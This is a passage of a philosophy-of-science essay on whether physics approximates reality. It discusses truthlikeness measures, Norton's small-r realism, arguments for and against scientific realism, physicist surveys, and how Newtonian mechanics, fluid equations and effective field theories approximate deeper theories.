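This reply is convincing for the weather, but less so for physics. Physicists routinely replace the positions of two bodies with the position of their centre of mass and the distance between them, and neither pair is obviously more natural. Classical mechanics can take either position or momentum as basic alongside mass. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science would discover which properties are natural, and that the best guess at them is the basic terms of the best fundamental physics. He may be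 right, but the reply then becomes partly circular when it is used to judge how close that same physics is to the truth.

Believers in natural properties can answer that everyone needs something like them. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green, but nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that this kind of dependence on language affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence. Miller's argument is therefore hardly a special reason to give up on truthlikeness, though ranking theories still relies on a judgement about which properties matter.

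John Eyre, who approaches the problem through weather forecasting, thinks philosophers have left out measurement uncertainty. In *Corroboration and uncertainty* (2024), Eyre replaces the yes-or-no features with numbers, such as 1 for hot and −1 for cold, and supposes that the measurements of heat, rain and wind have equal and independent errors. In Miller's terms, the errors are no longer independent, because a mistake about the heat also affects whether the weather seems Minnesotan. Once Eyre allows for this, "cold, rainy and windy" gets a penalty of 4 and "cold, dry and still" gets 12 in both vocabularies, so the ranking stays the same.

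However, Eyre concedes that the ranking would be reversed if the errors were independent in Miller's terms. The calculation therefore replaces the choice of vocabulary with a choice of error pattern. This is still useful, because scientists can check how the errors of thermometers and rain gauges are related. But it makes closeness depend partly on the instruments people happen to use, which seems wrong if closeness is a relation between a theory and the world.

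Tichý later denied that the two vocabularies express the same claims. In the ordinary vocabulary, the true weather and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one feature, while their supposed translations differ in three. If such distances are part of what a claim means, the translation fails and there is no contradiction. Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* also rejects Miller's demand that closeness survive translation, and makes closeness relative to a system of concepts. This is a serious problem for a realist, because two groups of forecasters could make what look like the same predictions about the same weather, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

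It seems better to measure closeness to the truth relative to a question. An umbrella seller wants to know whether it is raining, and "cold, rainy and windy" gives the right answer. A climatologist who wants to know whether heat and rain go together that day gets the right answer from "cold, dry and still". Changing the language doesn't change whether a description answers the question correctly. An umbrella seller who spoke only in Miller's terms would ask whether the weather was hot if and only if it was Minnesotan, which is equivalent to asking whether it is raining, and the same forecast would still give the right answer.

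Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also measures closeness relative to a set of possible answers, and gives examples that no single formula seems to fit. Suppose a house holds 90 human legs and everyone in it has two. Mărginean thinks 94 is a better answer than 91, because 91 is impossible. Someone buying single socks for the house might prefer 91 because it is closer to 90. If Bob has 8 dollars, an estimate of 16 is twice as far off as an estimate of 4 when measured by subtraction, but the two are equally far off when measured by ratio. People can usually choose between these measures if they know what they want the number for.

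The drawback is that "closest to reality" then has no definite meaning until someone specifies the questions. The Tichý–Miller proof shows that when one false theory is compared with another, the worse one will always do better on some question, however contrived. Anyone who calls a theory the best approximation therefore has to say which questions it answers best, and to choose those questions before knowing which theory will do best.

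Margins of error for one pair of quantities can be converted into margins for another pair, but a ranking of theories by accuracy can reverse when the quantities change. In Fitelson's example, suppose a physicist knows only that Theory 2 is off by at most 0.1 for u and is exactly right about v. It follows that the theory is off by at most 0.2 for p and 0.3 for q. The margins are different, but both sets are correct. The claim that Theory 2 is closer than Theory 1, however, is true for one pair of quantities and false for the other.

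### Estimating closeness when the truth is unknown

All these measures compare a theory with the truth, which scientists don't know. Critics of truthlikeness conclude that it is useless, because we could tell how close a theory is to the truth only if we already knew the truth, and then we wouldn't need the measure.

Learning more truths does not guarantee that scientists get closer to the truth. Suppose someone believes that the number of planets is either 7 or 100, and then learns, correctly, that it is more than 7. That person now believes that there are 100 planets, and is further from the truth than before.

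Niiniluoto's answer is that we can estimate closeness as we estimate other things we can't observe directly. List the possible truths C₁, C₂ and so on, and give each a probability based on the evidence. The expected truthlikeness of a theory A is then

ETL(A) = Σ TL(A if Cᵢ is true) × P(Cᵢ given the evidence),

where TL is truthlikeness and P is probability. For the weather, it is simpler to count expected errors, so that a lower figure is better. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it is hot, rainy and windy, a 30% chance that it is hot, rainy and still, and a 10% chance that it is cold, dry and still. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" would then be wrong about one, two and two features respectively, so its expected number of errors is

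0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4.

For "cold, dry and still" the figure is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4. Without knowing the truth, the forecaster can reasonably judge that "cold, rainy and windy" is closer to it. This is so even though the forecaster is certain that "cold, rainy and windy" is false, while "cold, dry and still" has a 10% chance of being exactly right.

This answers the charge of uselessness if the list of possible truths is good enough. The list is complete for the weather but not for fundamental physics, because nobody can assign a sensible probability to a theory that nobody has thought of. A physicist who estimated the truthlikeness of Newton's theory of gravity in 1850 would not have listed general relativity.

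The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes a simple model in which the world contains a limited number of kinds of things. As observations accumulate, a theory's expected truthlikeness approaches its actual truthlikeness, as long as every kind that exists eventually appears in the evidence. If one kind never appears, the estimates instead approach how close to the truth the theory would be if only the observed kinds existed, and the omission would not be apparent from them.

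Scientists can compare two theories' test results without a list of possible truths or any probabilities. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)*, if every experiment that refutes theory A also refutes theory B, and A makes some correct predictions that B doesn't, this supports the view that A is closer to the truth. The strength of this support depends on the range of experiments, and the comparison doesn't show how far A is from the truth.

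### Norton's objection to "approximately true"

Many realists avoid these difficulties by calling the best theories "approximately true" and leaving the phrase undefined. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, objects that the phrase is opaque, since it indicates that something is wrong with a theory but gives no idea what.

Norton's example is the Washington Monument, which is a little under 554 feet 8 inches tall. "The monument is approximately 560 feet tall" is clear enough, and anyone who wants more precision can replace "approximately" with "within 10 feet". Suppose someone instead says, "It is approximately true that the Washington Monument, a granite column in the Mall, is 560 feet tall." If this is only a clumsy way to give the approximate height, it does no harm. Otherwise, any part of the description could be wrong. The monument might stand just outside the Mall, or be only partly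 granite, or be an obelisk and not strictly a column.

According to Norton, realists who call a theory approximately true usually can't say where it is inaccurate. A cautious Newtonian in the nineteenth century could have said that Newton's theory was approximately true, but couldn't have said where it was wrong, because nobody yet knew that its rule for adding velocities fails near the speed of light. Norton doesn't think that formal definitions of truthlikeness help, because they don't identify which parts of a particular theory resemble the truth. Identifying those parts would take more evidence than scientists have, since they have already used all the available evidence to judge the theory.

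The best reply is to say which quantities are approximated, as the first sentence about the monument does. Norton accepts that stating a measure of closeness removes the problem in such cases. A nineteenth-century Newtonian could have said that the theory gave the positions of certain planets to within a stated angle, over the period for which astronomers had good observations. That claim was clear at the time, and relativity didn't refute it. A modern physicist can add that when Newton's rule is used to combine two speeds of 30 kilometres a second in the same direction, each about the Earth's orbital speed, the total is too high by about one part in a hundred million.

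Naming the quantities also greatly weakens Miller's argument, since a claim about u and v doesn't compete with a claim about p and q. But the reply applies only to what can be given a margin of error. Norton mentions the harder problem of how a Newtonian particle, which always has a definite position and velocity, could be "approximately" a quantum particle. Physicists can calculate the error in the position Newton's laws predict for a ball or a planet, but there is no agreed scale for measuring how wrong those laws are about what matter is.

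## What it means to call a theory the best available

If physicists agreed on which questions matter and ranked their theories by how well each one answers them, the top theory would be the best available, but it could still be far from the truth. Concluding that it is close to the truth requires a further premise, either about the other candidates or about what makes theories succeed.

### The best of a bad lot

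Scientists often look for the theory that would best explain the evidence if it were true, and then believe that theory. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this method may pick out only "the best of a bad lot". A detective with three suspects might rank them correctly by how well the evidence fits each one, but this won't solve the murder if the killer is a fourth person nobody has thought of.

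Adding "somebody else" to the list wouldn't help, because "somebody else" doesn't predict any particular fingerprints. The same goes for "some theory that nobody has thought of".

The ranking may also be unreliable. Scientists judge explanations by virtues such as simplicity, coherence and scope, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these can favour different theories. It is also unclear why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true.

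Realists can reply that a detective must know a lot about people, poisons and locks to rank suspects well. Similarly, scientists judge new theories partly by their fit with existing beliefs, and they would judge poorly if most of those beliefs were wrong. So anyone who grants that scientists rank theories reliably has already granted that they know a good deal about the world. Van Fraassen could avoid this conclusion by granting only that scientists are good at telling which theory fits the observations. Realists can also point out that the best of a bad lot may be partly right, just as a detective may have the wrong suspect but be right that the victim was poisoned.

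In 2006, Kyle Stanford turned the worry into a historical argument, which he called "the problem of unconceived alternatives". His alternatives are ordinary scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet, unlike the artificial rivals that earlier philosophers had invented to copy all of a theory's predictions. He argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that the evidence of their time supported as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists have often adopted those overlooked theories. General relativity, for example, fits what astronomers had measured by 1850 about as well as Newton's theory does.

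Applying this record to present scientists requires assuming that they resemble past scientists in the relevant way. *Small-r realism* discusses the work of Elay Shech, who looked for a resemblance in scientists' methods, traits and styles of explanation, and found too much variation to support the inference. This is a good reason not to draw one conclusion about every science.

The problem is also more serious for some claims than for others. Carl Hoefer defends realism only about those parts of science that we can't imagine being seriously mistaken unless we doubt nearly everything. He includes present chemistry but leaves out quantum theory. Norton agrees with leaving it out, because physicists still disagree about how to solve its basic problems. But he thinks that being unable to imagine an error gives limited protection against being wrong, since nineteenth-century physicists could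 not have imagined quantum theory either. If Hoefer is right, the physics usually considered most fundamental is the physics we have least reason to take literally.

### Success as evidence of truth

The best-known argument for realism starts from how well science works. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that every philosophy except realism makes this success "a miracle". Physicists use their theory of electrons to build devices and to predict measurements to many decimal places. The theory's success would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing like electrons existed.

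A similar argument applies to single observations. Ian Hacking's example is the small dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under both light and electron microscopes. The two instruments work by very different physical processes, so it would be strange for both to show the same bodies if the bodies weren't there. The agreement is weaker evidence if someone has adjusted one instrument until its images match the other's.

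Van Fraassen doesn't think the success of science needs a realist explanation. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful, much as the animals alive today are bound to be fairly well adapted. This explains why scientists have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. If a basketball coach picks only tall players, that explains why everyone on the team is tall, but not why any particular player grew tall, which depends on genes and diet.

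Even if the truth of a theory would explain its success, it doesn't follow that a successful theory is probably true. Some philosophers think the miracle argument commits the base-rate fallacy, as people do when they interpret a medical test without considering how rare the disease is. Suppose a test catches every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for one healthy person in ten. If the disease is rare, most people who test positive are healthy.

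A theory's success corresponds to a positive test result. Suppose that every approximately true theory succeeds, and that 5% of the others succeed anyway. The table shows the outcome for 2,000 candidate theories.

| | If 1% are approximately true | If half are approximately true |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately true and successful | 20 | 1,000 |
| Successful but not approximately true | 99 | 50 |
| Chance that a successful theory is approximately true | 17% | 95% |

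So the same success can be weak or strong evidence, depending on what proportion of the candidates were approximately true. Nobody knows that proportion, and it isn't clear what should count as a candidate. The proportion is presumably tiny if every idea in a physicist's notebook counts, but it may be much higher if only ideas that fit well-tested background knowledge do.

The 5% figure is equally uncertain. Realists often say that the success that matters is predicting something new, which a false theory is less likely to do by luck. If only one false theory in a thousand succeeded in this way, a successful theory would be about 91% likely to be approximately true, even if only 1% of candidates were. John Worrall objects that stating the miracle argument in terms of probabilities misrepresents it. But a realist who gives up probabilities still has to explain why success should convince anyone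 who began with serious doubts.

Norton thinks that "success" and "explanation" are too vague for a general argument. Some good explanations contain deliberate simplifications, such as a weather forecaster's "cold front", so a good explanation isn't necessarily true. The argument can still work in individual cases where one can compare a theory with a particular rival that the evidence counts against, as Darwin did in arguing for natural selection.

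### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that were once successful but whose central terms, by present standards, refer to nothing. They include theories of the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston that chemists thought burning materials released, caloric, and the ether that was supposed to carry light waves. Laudan said the list could go on "ad nauseam".

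Philosophers have drawn two arguments from this history. The first, known as the pessimistic induction, is that scientists will eventually reject present theories too, because they have rejected so many successful ones before. The second uses Laudan's cases as counterexamples to the claim that only truth could explain success, and makes no prediction about present theories.

The pessimistic induction also has a base-rate problem, because a list of false but successful theories does not show what share of successful theories are false. Each column of the table above contains at least 50 false but successful theories, more than four times as many as Laudan listed. Yet most successful theories are false in one column, while nearly all are approximately true in the other.

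Moti Mizrahi drew random samples from inventories of past theories and laws to estimate the share that scientists have abandoned. They had abandoned six of the 40 theories (15%) and five of the 40 laws (12.5%). The samples are small, and the inventories would underrepresent failures if they favoured names that scientists still use. Mizrahi's figures show that Laudan's list isn't a fair sample, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how likely present theories are to last. Norton doubts that one can treat theories from different fields and centuries as a single population.

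A more serious objection, from Stathis Psillos, is that the pessimistic induction ignores the evidence for present theories. An astronomer shouldn't doubt that the Earth goes round the sun merely because Ptolemy, who also had evidence, thought otherwise. An antirealist can answer that past scientists were just as impressed by their evidence as present scientists are by theirs. That is a reason to check whether the present evidence is better, and for the Earth's orbit it clearly is. The history of failure should count for more against a theory about energies no experiment has reached, because such a theory has less evidence in its favor.

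Laudan's cases work better as counterexamples, because even a few of them show that a theory can succeed without being true about its central subject. A realist can accept this if they claim only that success makes approximate truth likely, but they have to explain these cases if they claim that success would be a miracle unless the theory were approximately true.

### Which theories and parts to believe

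Some realists respond to these cases by defending only mature theories, meaning ones from well-established fields that have survived serious tests, and by giving theories the most credit for new predictions. This removes much of Laudan's list, such as the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids.

A theory can correctly predict something new and surprising even if its central substance doesn't exist. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel treated light as waves in an elastic ether. Siméon Poisson noticed that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

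Other realists believe only some parts of a theory. Philip Kitcher recommends believing the "working posits" that produce a theory's successes, but not its "idle parts". Structural realists believe what a theory says about relations, while Hacking believed in the entities that experimenters can use as tools. He held that physicists who use electrons to study something else have excellent reason to believe in electrons, whatever happens to theories about them. Norton replies that if successful use is a reason to believe in entities, it is equally a reason to believe theories. Engineers use Newton's mechanics on one system after another, and physicists keep deriving correct results from special relativity.

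Psillos counts a hypothesis as essential to a prediction if the rest of the theory couldn't yield the prediction without it and no other available hypothesis could take its place. Timothy Lyons objects that one can nearly always find a replacement, so nothing would count as essential. Psillos had foreseen this problem and required that the replacement have independent support and not be made up for the purpose. But Norton finds these conditions too vague to settle disputes.

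Sadi Carnot's work shows how hard the test is to apply. In 1824 Carnot derived the limits on how much work a heat engine can do, while believing that heat was caloric, a substance that is never created or destroyed. Psillos argues that Carnot's result needed only the impossibility of perpetual motion, and so didn't depend on the false theory. Norton disagrees, on the grounds that Carnot assumed an engine must pass heat from something hot to something cold because he thought heat was indestructible and had to go somewhere.

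Without that assumption, one might expect an engine to turn all its heat into work. By modern thermodynamics, an ideal engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most

1 − 300/500 = 40%

of the heat it takes in into work, so 1,000 joules of heat yield at most 400 joules of work. The conservation of energy alone would allow 1,000. When William Thomson rebuilt the theory without caloric in 1852, he had to add a separate principle, now part of the second law of thermodynamics, to get Carnot's limit back. If Norton is right, a false belief was one of the working parts.

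Scientists' judgements about which part of a theory explains its success can change as science does. In the eighteenth century James Bradley explained why the Earth's motion makes the stars appear to shift, and he could reasonably have taken this success as support for Newton's rule for adding velocities. Since Einstein, physicists have credited only the narrower claim that Newton's rule gives nearly the right direction for the starlight in this case. So scientists can often identify the successful part of an old theory, but their judgements about which parts of a present theory will last are much less certain.

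### Two readings of "best approximated"

Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, holds that science aims for theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Something is observable if a person could perceive it with unaided senses in the right conditions, which includes planets but not protons. Constructive empiricists, like realists, take literally the claim that protons exist, but they don't feel obliged to believe or disbelieve it. They therefore don't need to identify which parts of a theory are true beyond what people can observe.

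Constructive empiricists and realists can both say that physics best approximates reality. Constructive empiricists mean that it comes closer than its rivals to fitting everything people could observe, while realists mean that it comes closer to how things are, including what nobody can observe. Two people could therefore agree on that statement and on the result of every experiment but disagree about whether protons exist.

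This difference affects arguments about consciousness. Someone who says that science supports physicalism is usually thinking of things like ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of nerve cells. On the constructive empiricist's reading, one can accept neuroscience without believing that ion channels exist, so accepting it gives no reason to believe that pain consists of their activity. Only the realist reading of "best approximated" supports that conclusion, and only partly.

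The line between observable and unobservable is hard to defend as a limit on what we can know. *small-e empiricism, Briefly* (Norton, 2026) describes experience as a physical process that runs from a system, often through instruments, to us. Astronomers stopped relying on the eyepiece more than a century ago, and computers now process much of what telescopes record. Scientists can report any convenient stage of this process and, if they doubt the report, fall back on a stage closer to themselves.

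A theory can be better supported than a claim about what someone has seen. The evidence for the conservation of energy, for example, is far stronger than the evidence for any report of a working perpetual motion machine.

### Small-r realism

Norton calls the resulting position "small-r realism". It holds that experience can very strongly support the truth of particular scientific claims, but that neither experience nor anything else can make them certain. According to *Small-r realism*, realists have usually believed both that we have the means to learn deep truths about the world and that present science has used them successfully. Norton accepts the first belief as a general doctrine but thinks the second needs checking case by case. The claim that the universe is expanding passes easily, while no theory of quantum gravity has comparable support.

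Norton compares the risk of error with an everyday risk. The average 20-year-old American will live about 20,319 more days. Someone that age who concludes each morning that they won't die that day will, on average, be right 20,318 times and wrong once, but the conclusion is reasonable every time, including the last.

The comparison shows why a belief can be reasonable without being certain, but it makes the risk look easier to estimate than it is. Insurers know how many 20-year-olds die each year, but there are no such statistics for fundamental theories. The bad-lot problem is also greatest where scientists have the least idea what they might be missing.

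Even strong evidence for a claim may not settle what the claim means. When a kilogram of water boils at normal pressure, its entropy rises by 6.0471 kilojoules per kelvin. No one disputes this figure, which is the heat supplied divided by the temperature. But physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether entropy is a real physical quantity like energy, a measure of information, or something that reflects our limited control over molecules.

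Before Norton, Asay's *Going Local* defended judging the sciences one by one, on the grounds that they are too varied for a single verdict. Marques (2026), in *Practice-Constituted Realism*, objects that a related view, which limits belief to certain parts of successful theories, assumes theories have a definite meaning apart from scientific practice. Marques instead treats a theory as a formal structure and holds that scientists settle what would make it true through their use of it. This resembles the earlier point that a model needs a key before it is accurate or inaccurate. Marques's argument doesn't defeat case-by-case realism, because evidence can still show that a claim is true once practice has fixed what it means.

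On Norton's view, then, calling physics as a whole the best available doesn't establish how much of it we should believe. Someone who bases a conclusion about the mind on physics has to say which physical claims the conclusion depends on and how good the evidence is for each.

### Perspectival and pragmatist realism

Defenders of two other recent positions also call themselves realists but give up more. Perspectival realists hold that scientific knowledge always comes from some point of view. Ronald Giere compared it to colour vision. A surface counts as yellow only relative to a visual system like ours, and he thought that scientific claims similarly depend on instruments and theories. For Michela Massimi, a scientific perspective is the practice of a real community at a particular time and place, including its claims, equipment and standards for judging whether those claims are reliable.

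Norton regards perspectivism as antirealism and tests it on an event of 17 August 2017. Detectors picked up gravitational waves for about 100 seconds, other instruments recorded a burst of gamma rays, and telescopes then observed the source in X-rays, ultraviolet, visible light, infrared and radio. The scientists concluded that two neutron stars had merged in the galaxy NGC 4993. Norton argues that perspectivists could only list a merger "in the X-ray perspective", another "in the radio perspective" and so on, whereas the scientists combined the observations to establish a single event that didn't depend on any of them.

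This seems right about Giere, who wrote that adding perspectives doesn't eliminate them. It is less clearly right about Massimi's definition, because a community's equipment and standards may determine how it justifies a claim without determining whether the claim is true. But Massimi has also written that there cannot be an "objective, unique, true description" of the world, because knowledge always has a vantage point. That doesn't follow, since a mountain has a single height even though everyone who photographs it stands somewhere, and surveyors can work out that height from several positions.

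In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), the pragmatist philosopher Hasok Chang says that we can't know whether we have found the truth about a world independent of our ideas. He proposes calling something real if people can use it in coherent activities that rely on its existence and basic properties. An activity is coherent, roughly, if its parts fit together well enough to achieve its aims. By this standard, electrons are real because people can build microscopes that depend on them. It is less clear whether the standard also makes real the rotating sphere of stars that navigators used to find their way. Chang might say that navigation doesn't rely on the sphere's existence, but it is hard to explain why without saying that the sphere isn't really there.

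Norton thinks Chang relies on a false choice between assured truth and no truth at all, when strong but fallible evidence is enough. On Norton's view, "reality is best approximated by science" means that particular scientific claims are probably true. On Massimi's, it means that they are reliable from a community's perspective, and on Chang's, that acting on them works. Only Norton's meaning directly supports a conclusion about what consciousness is.

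### What physicists and philosophers think

Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber's *Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism* reports a 2021 survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. Participants rated 30 statements from 0 ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100 ("This strikes me as exactly right"). The researchers calculated a realism score from 22 of the statements. The physicists averaged 68.9 and the philosophers 64.5, so both groups leaned towards realism. Sixty-two of the philosophers described themselves as scientific realists, though they could choose several labels.

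The physicists' agreement varied a good deal with the wording.

| Statement | Physicists' average |
|---|---|
| Something in the world behaves like an electron | 87.0 |
| Electrons exist | 85.3 |
| Our best physical theories are true or approximately true | 74.0 |
| General relativity is a true theory | 70.5 |
| Our most successful physics shows us what the world is really like | 64.8 |
| Newtonian mechanics is a true theory | 62.5 |
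| The best current theories will be largely refuted in the next centuries | 51.4 |

Physicists' agreement was about nine points higher for the claim that their best theories are "true or approximately true" than for the claim that physics shows what the world is really like. The word "approximately" may explain some of this gap, but "really" may also have discouraged agreement.

Many physicists must use "true" loosely. Newton's mechanics and general relativity contradict each other, yet one group of 79 physicists rated the truth of Newton's mechanics at 79.3 on average and that of general relativity at 87.2. They may have meant that each theory is accurate where physicists normally use it.

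The physicists also disagreed more than the averages show. Henne and colleagues sorted them into five groups by their answers, and one group of 61 largely treated theories as tools for prediction. Even this group gave 76.7 to the statement that something in the world behaves like an electron. Experimental physicists were no more realist than theoretical ones, which is a little surprising if handling electrons in a laboratory convinces people that electrons exist. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited physicists by emailing people who had published in journals and asking colleagues to pass on the link.

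In a larger survey, *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*, Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026) found a similar mixture of confidence and doubt among 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists. The respondents leaned towards realism, the natural scientists more than the social scientists, but they also modestly endorsed the pessimistic induction. The fields that were most realist overall were also the most sceptical about the unobservable things in their own theories. A scientist can consistently expect a theory to be replaced and still think it close to the truth, provided the replacement will agree with it closely wherever it has worked well.

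## How physical theories approximate one another

When a new theory replaces a successful old one, physicists can usually calculate how closely the two agree and where they differ. The change from Newton's physics to Einstein's is a good example because the mathematics is short.

### Newton's physics as a limit of Einstein's

Suppose a train passes a platform at speed v, and a lamp flashes somewhere along the track. A person on the platform records the flash at position x and time t, and a passenger records it at position x′ and time t′. Both measure from the place and moment at which they passed each other. In Newton's physics, the Galilean transformation connects their records:

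x′ = x − vt and t′ = t.

In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the Lorentz transformation takes its place:

x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If v is much smaller than c, γ is very nearly 1 + v²/2c². At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, γ differs from 1 by about 5 parts in a billion. Replacing γ with 1 turns Einstein's rule for position into Newton's. At 90% of the speed of light, γ is about 2.3, so the same replacement would be badly wrong.

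Einstein's rule for time also contains the term vx/c², which grows with distance. At 30 kilometres a second, this term is about 0.05 seconds for an event as far away as the Sun and about 250 years for one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. So Newton's rule for time is a good approximation only when the speed is low and the events are fairly close.

Textbooks sometimes recover Newton's rules by letting c grow to infinity, which removes both corrections. In Norton's terms this is an idealization, because it describes an imaginary world in which light takes no time to travel. Saying that the corrections are too small to matter for a real train is only an approximation, because it doesn't involve an imaginary world.

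Physicists who study single particles need relativity even when the correction is tiny. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, 2025) describes a trapped electron moving so slowly that its Lorentz factor, γ, exceeds 1 by only about a billionth. Without this relativistic correction, the electron's energy levels would be equally spaced, and physicists couldn't push it up one level without also driving it to higher ones. The paper contrasts this electron with the muon, a short-lived particle that resembles the electron but is 207 times heavier. A muon at rest lasts 2.2 millionths of a second on average. In a storage ring where γ is about 29, muons last about 64 millionths of a second, whereas in Newtonian physics their motion would not change their lifetime.

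### Mercury and the two pictures of gravity

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of those arcseconds, which leaves 43 unexplained. At that rate, the discrepancy would take more than 4,000 years to add up to the width of the full moon in the sky.

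The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who announced the discrepancy in 1859, suspected an omission. He had already explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers had found Neptune where he said it would be. For Mercury he again proposed unseen matter, near the Sun, but nobody found enough of it. This time the fault was an error in Newton's law. In general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, the orbit turns on each circuit by an extra angle of

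6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this gives 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century bring the total to 43. For the Earth, which is further out and orbits less often, the total is under 4.

The predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories converge as gravity gets weaker and speeds get lower, but their descriptions of gravity remain different. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on Mercury across empty space with a force that acts instantly. In Einstein's theory, the Sun curves spacetime, and Mercury follows the straightest path available through it. There is no gravitational force in this description, however small the curvature is.

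A defender of Newton can reply that his theory never needed the picture of gravity as a force. In the 1920s the mathematician Élie Cartan rewrote the theory so that gravity is curvature, as it is in general relativity, with exactly the same orbits. This brings the two pictures much closer together, but it also means that two centuries of correct orbits had given no reason to prefer a force to curvature. An astronomer in 1850 who believed in the force because the predictions worked believed more than the predictions supported. Similarly, the success of Fresnel's equations for light, which survive in Maxwell's theory, had not shown that there was an elastic ether.

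### A fluid made of molecules

Physicists now often design a theory to hold only within a certain range of scales. They call this an effective theory, and they can estimate its errors within that range.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model the flow of air and water, treat a fluid as continuous, meaning it could be divided forever. But real fluids consist of molecules. *Small-r realism* explains that the claim of continuity isn't literally true and that the equations are true only of averages over many molecules.

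The fluid description of air stops working at roughly the distance a molecule travels between collisions, about 68 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) at ordinary pressure. Far above that scale, the details of the molecules affect the flow only through a few quantities, such as density and viscosity (the fluid's resistance to flowing), which engineers can measure without knowing anything about molecules. Two gases with quite different molecules but the same density and viscosity will flow through a wide pipe in the same way.

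Closer to that scale, corrections appear. The equations normally assume that the gas touching a wall stands still, but in reality it slips slightly. In the standard first correction, this multiplies the flow through a round tube by

1 + 8λ/D,

where λ is the distance between collisions and D is the tube's width.

| Width of tube | Extra flow due to slipping |
|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 0.005% |
| 0.1 millimetres | 0.5% |
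| 0.01 millimetres | 5% |
| 0.001 millimetres | 54% |

An engineer can tell, without tracking individual molecules, that the uncorrected equations work very well for a gas pipe but poorly for a microscopic channel. In a tube 50 nanometres wide, the correction would be about ten times the uncorrected flow, so neither the corrected nor the uncorrected figure could be trusted.

This partly answers Norton's complaint that calling a theory "approximately true" gives no idea where it fails. But George Stokes couldn't have made the estimate when he worked on the equations in the 1840s, because nobody yet knew how far molecules travel between collisions. The estimate required some knowledge of the deeper theory. Nobody knows the theory underlying current particle physics, so particle physicists have to estimate errors without it.

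### Effective quantum field theories

Quantum field theory treats particles as disturbances in fields that fill space. The Standard Model, the quantum field theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, is the most precisely tested theory in physics.

Early calculations in quantum field theory gave infinite answers because they included ripples in the fields at every distance, however short. In the late 1940s physicists learned to remove the infinities through a procedure called renormalization. The results matched experiments extremely well, but Fraser points out in *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory* that the procedure looked ad hoc. Physicists used it because they had to get rid of the infinities, and they could not explain why the remaining numbers should be right. This is awkward for realists who take a theory's success as evidence that it is true.

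In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson developed the renormalization group, a method that gives a reason for this. A physicist first chooses a high energy Λ as a cutoff and leaves out all ripples with more energy. (In particle physics, higher energies correspond to shorter distances.) To lower the cutoff to an energy μ, the physicist calculates the combined effect of the ripples between μ and Λ and adjusts the strengths of the remaining interactions to compensate. The new theory has fewer ingredients but behaves the same way at low energies.

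When μ is far below Λ, most differences between theories at Λ stop mattering. Their effects either change the values of a few measurable constants, such as masses and charges, or shrink in proportion to some power of μ/Λ. Joseph Polchinski proved this in 1984 for a simple kind of field with weak interactions, and Fraser reports that physicists believe it holds for the Standard Model too. The constants play the same role as viscosity does for a fluid.

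Powers of μ/Λ, the ratio of an experiment's energy to the energy at which unknown physics begins, give an estimate of the theory's error. Suppose Λ is 10,000 GeV (a GeV is slightly more than the energy stored in a proton's mass) and the leading correction is proportional to (μ/Λ)². The theory's predictions for an experiment at 10 GeV should then be off by roughly (10/10,000)², or one part in a million. The physicist Sean Carroll uses similar reasoning to argue that undiscovered particles make no difference to the brain.

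In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described radioactive decay as an interaction between particles at a single point. This approximates the Standard Model's description, in which a particle called the W, with a mass of about 80 GeV, carries the interaction across a very short distance. The decay of a muon involves only about 0.1 GeV, so Fermi's theory should be wrong by roughly (0.1/80)², or between one and two parts in a million. At 80 GeV it should fail completely. Well before experimenters found the W in 1983, physicists knew that Fermi's theory had to fail at some energy, because at several hundred GeV it gives probabilities greater than 1.

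*Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) describes a tower of effective theories, each accurate over its own range of energies, and argues that physicists can derive the lower-energy description from the higher-energy one. The philosopher Jonathan Bain objects that the derivations rely on approximations and that the theories have different laws, so the lower theory isn't literally part of the higher one. That seems right, and it is equally true of Newton's and Einstein's theories. But physicists can still use one theory to work out how inaccurate another is, even if the first doesn't contain the second.

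### How precisely physicists have tested the Standard Model

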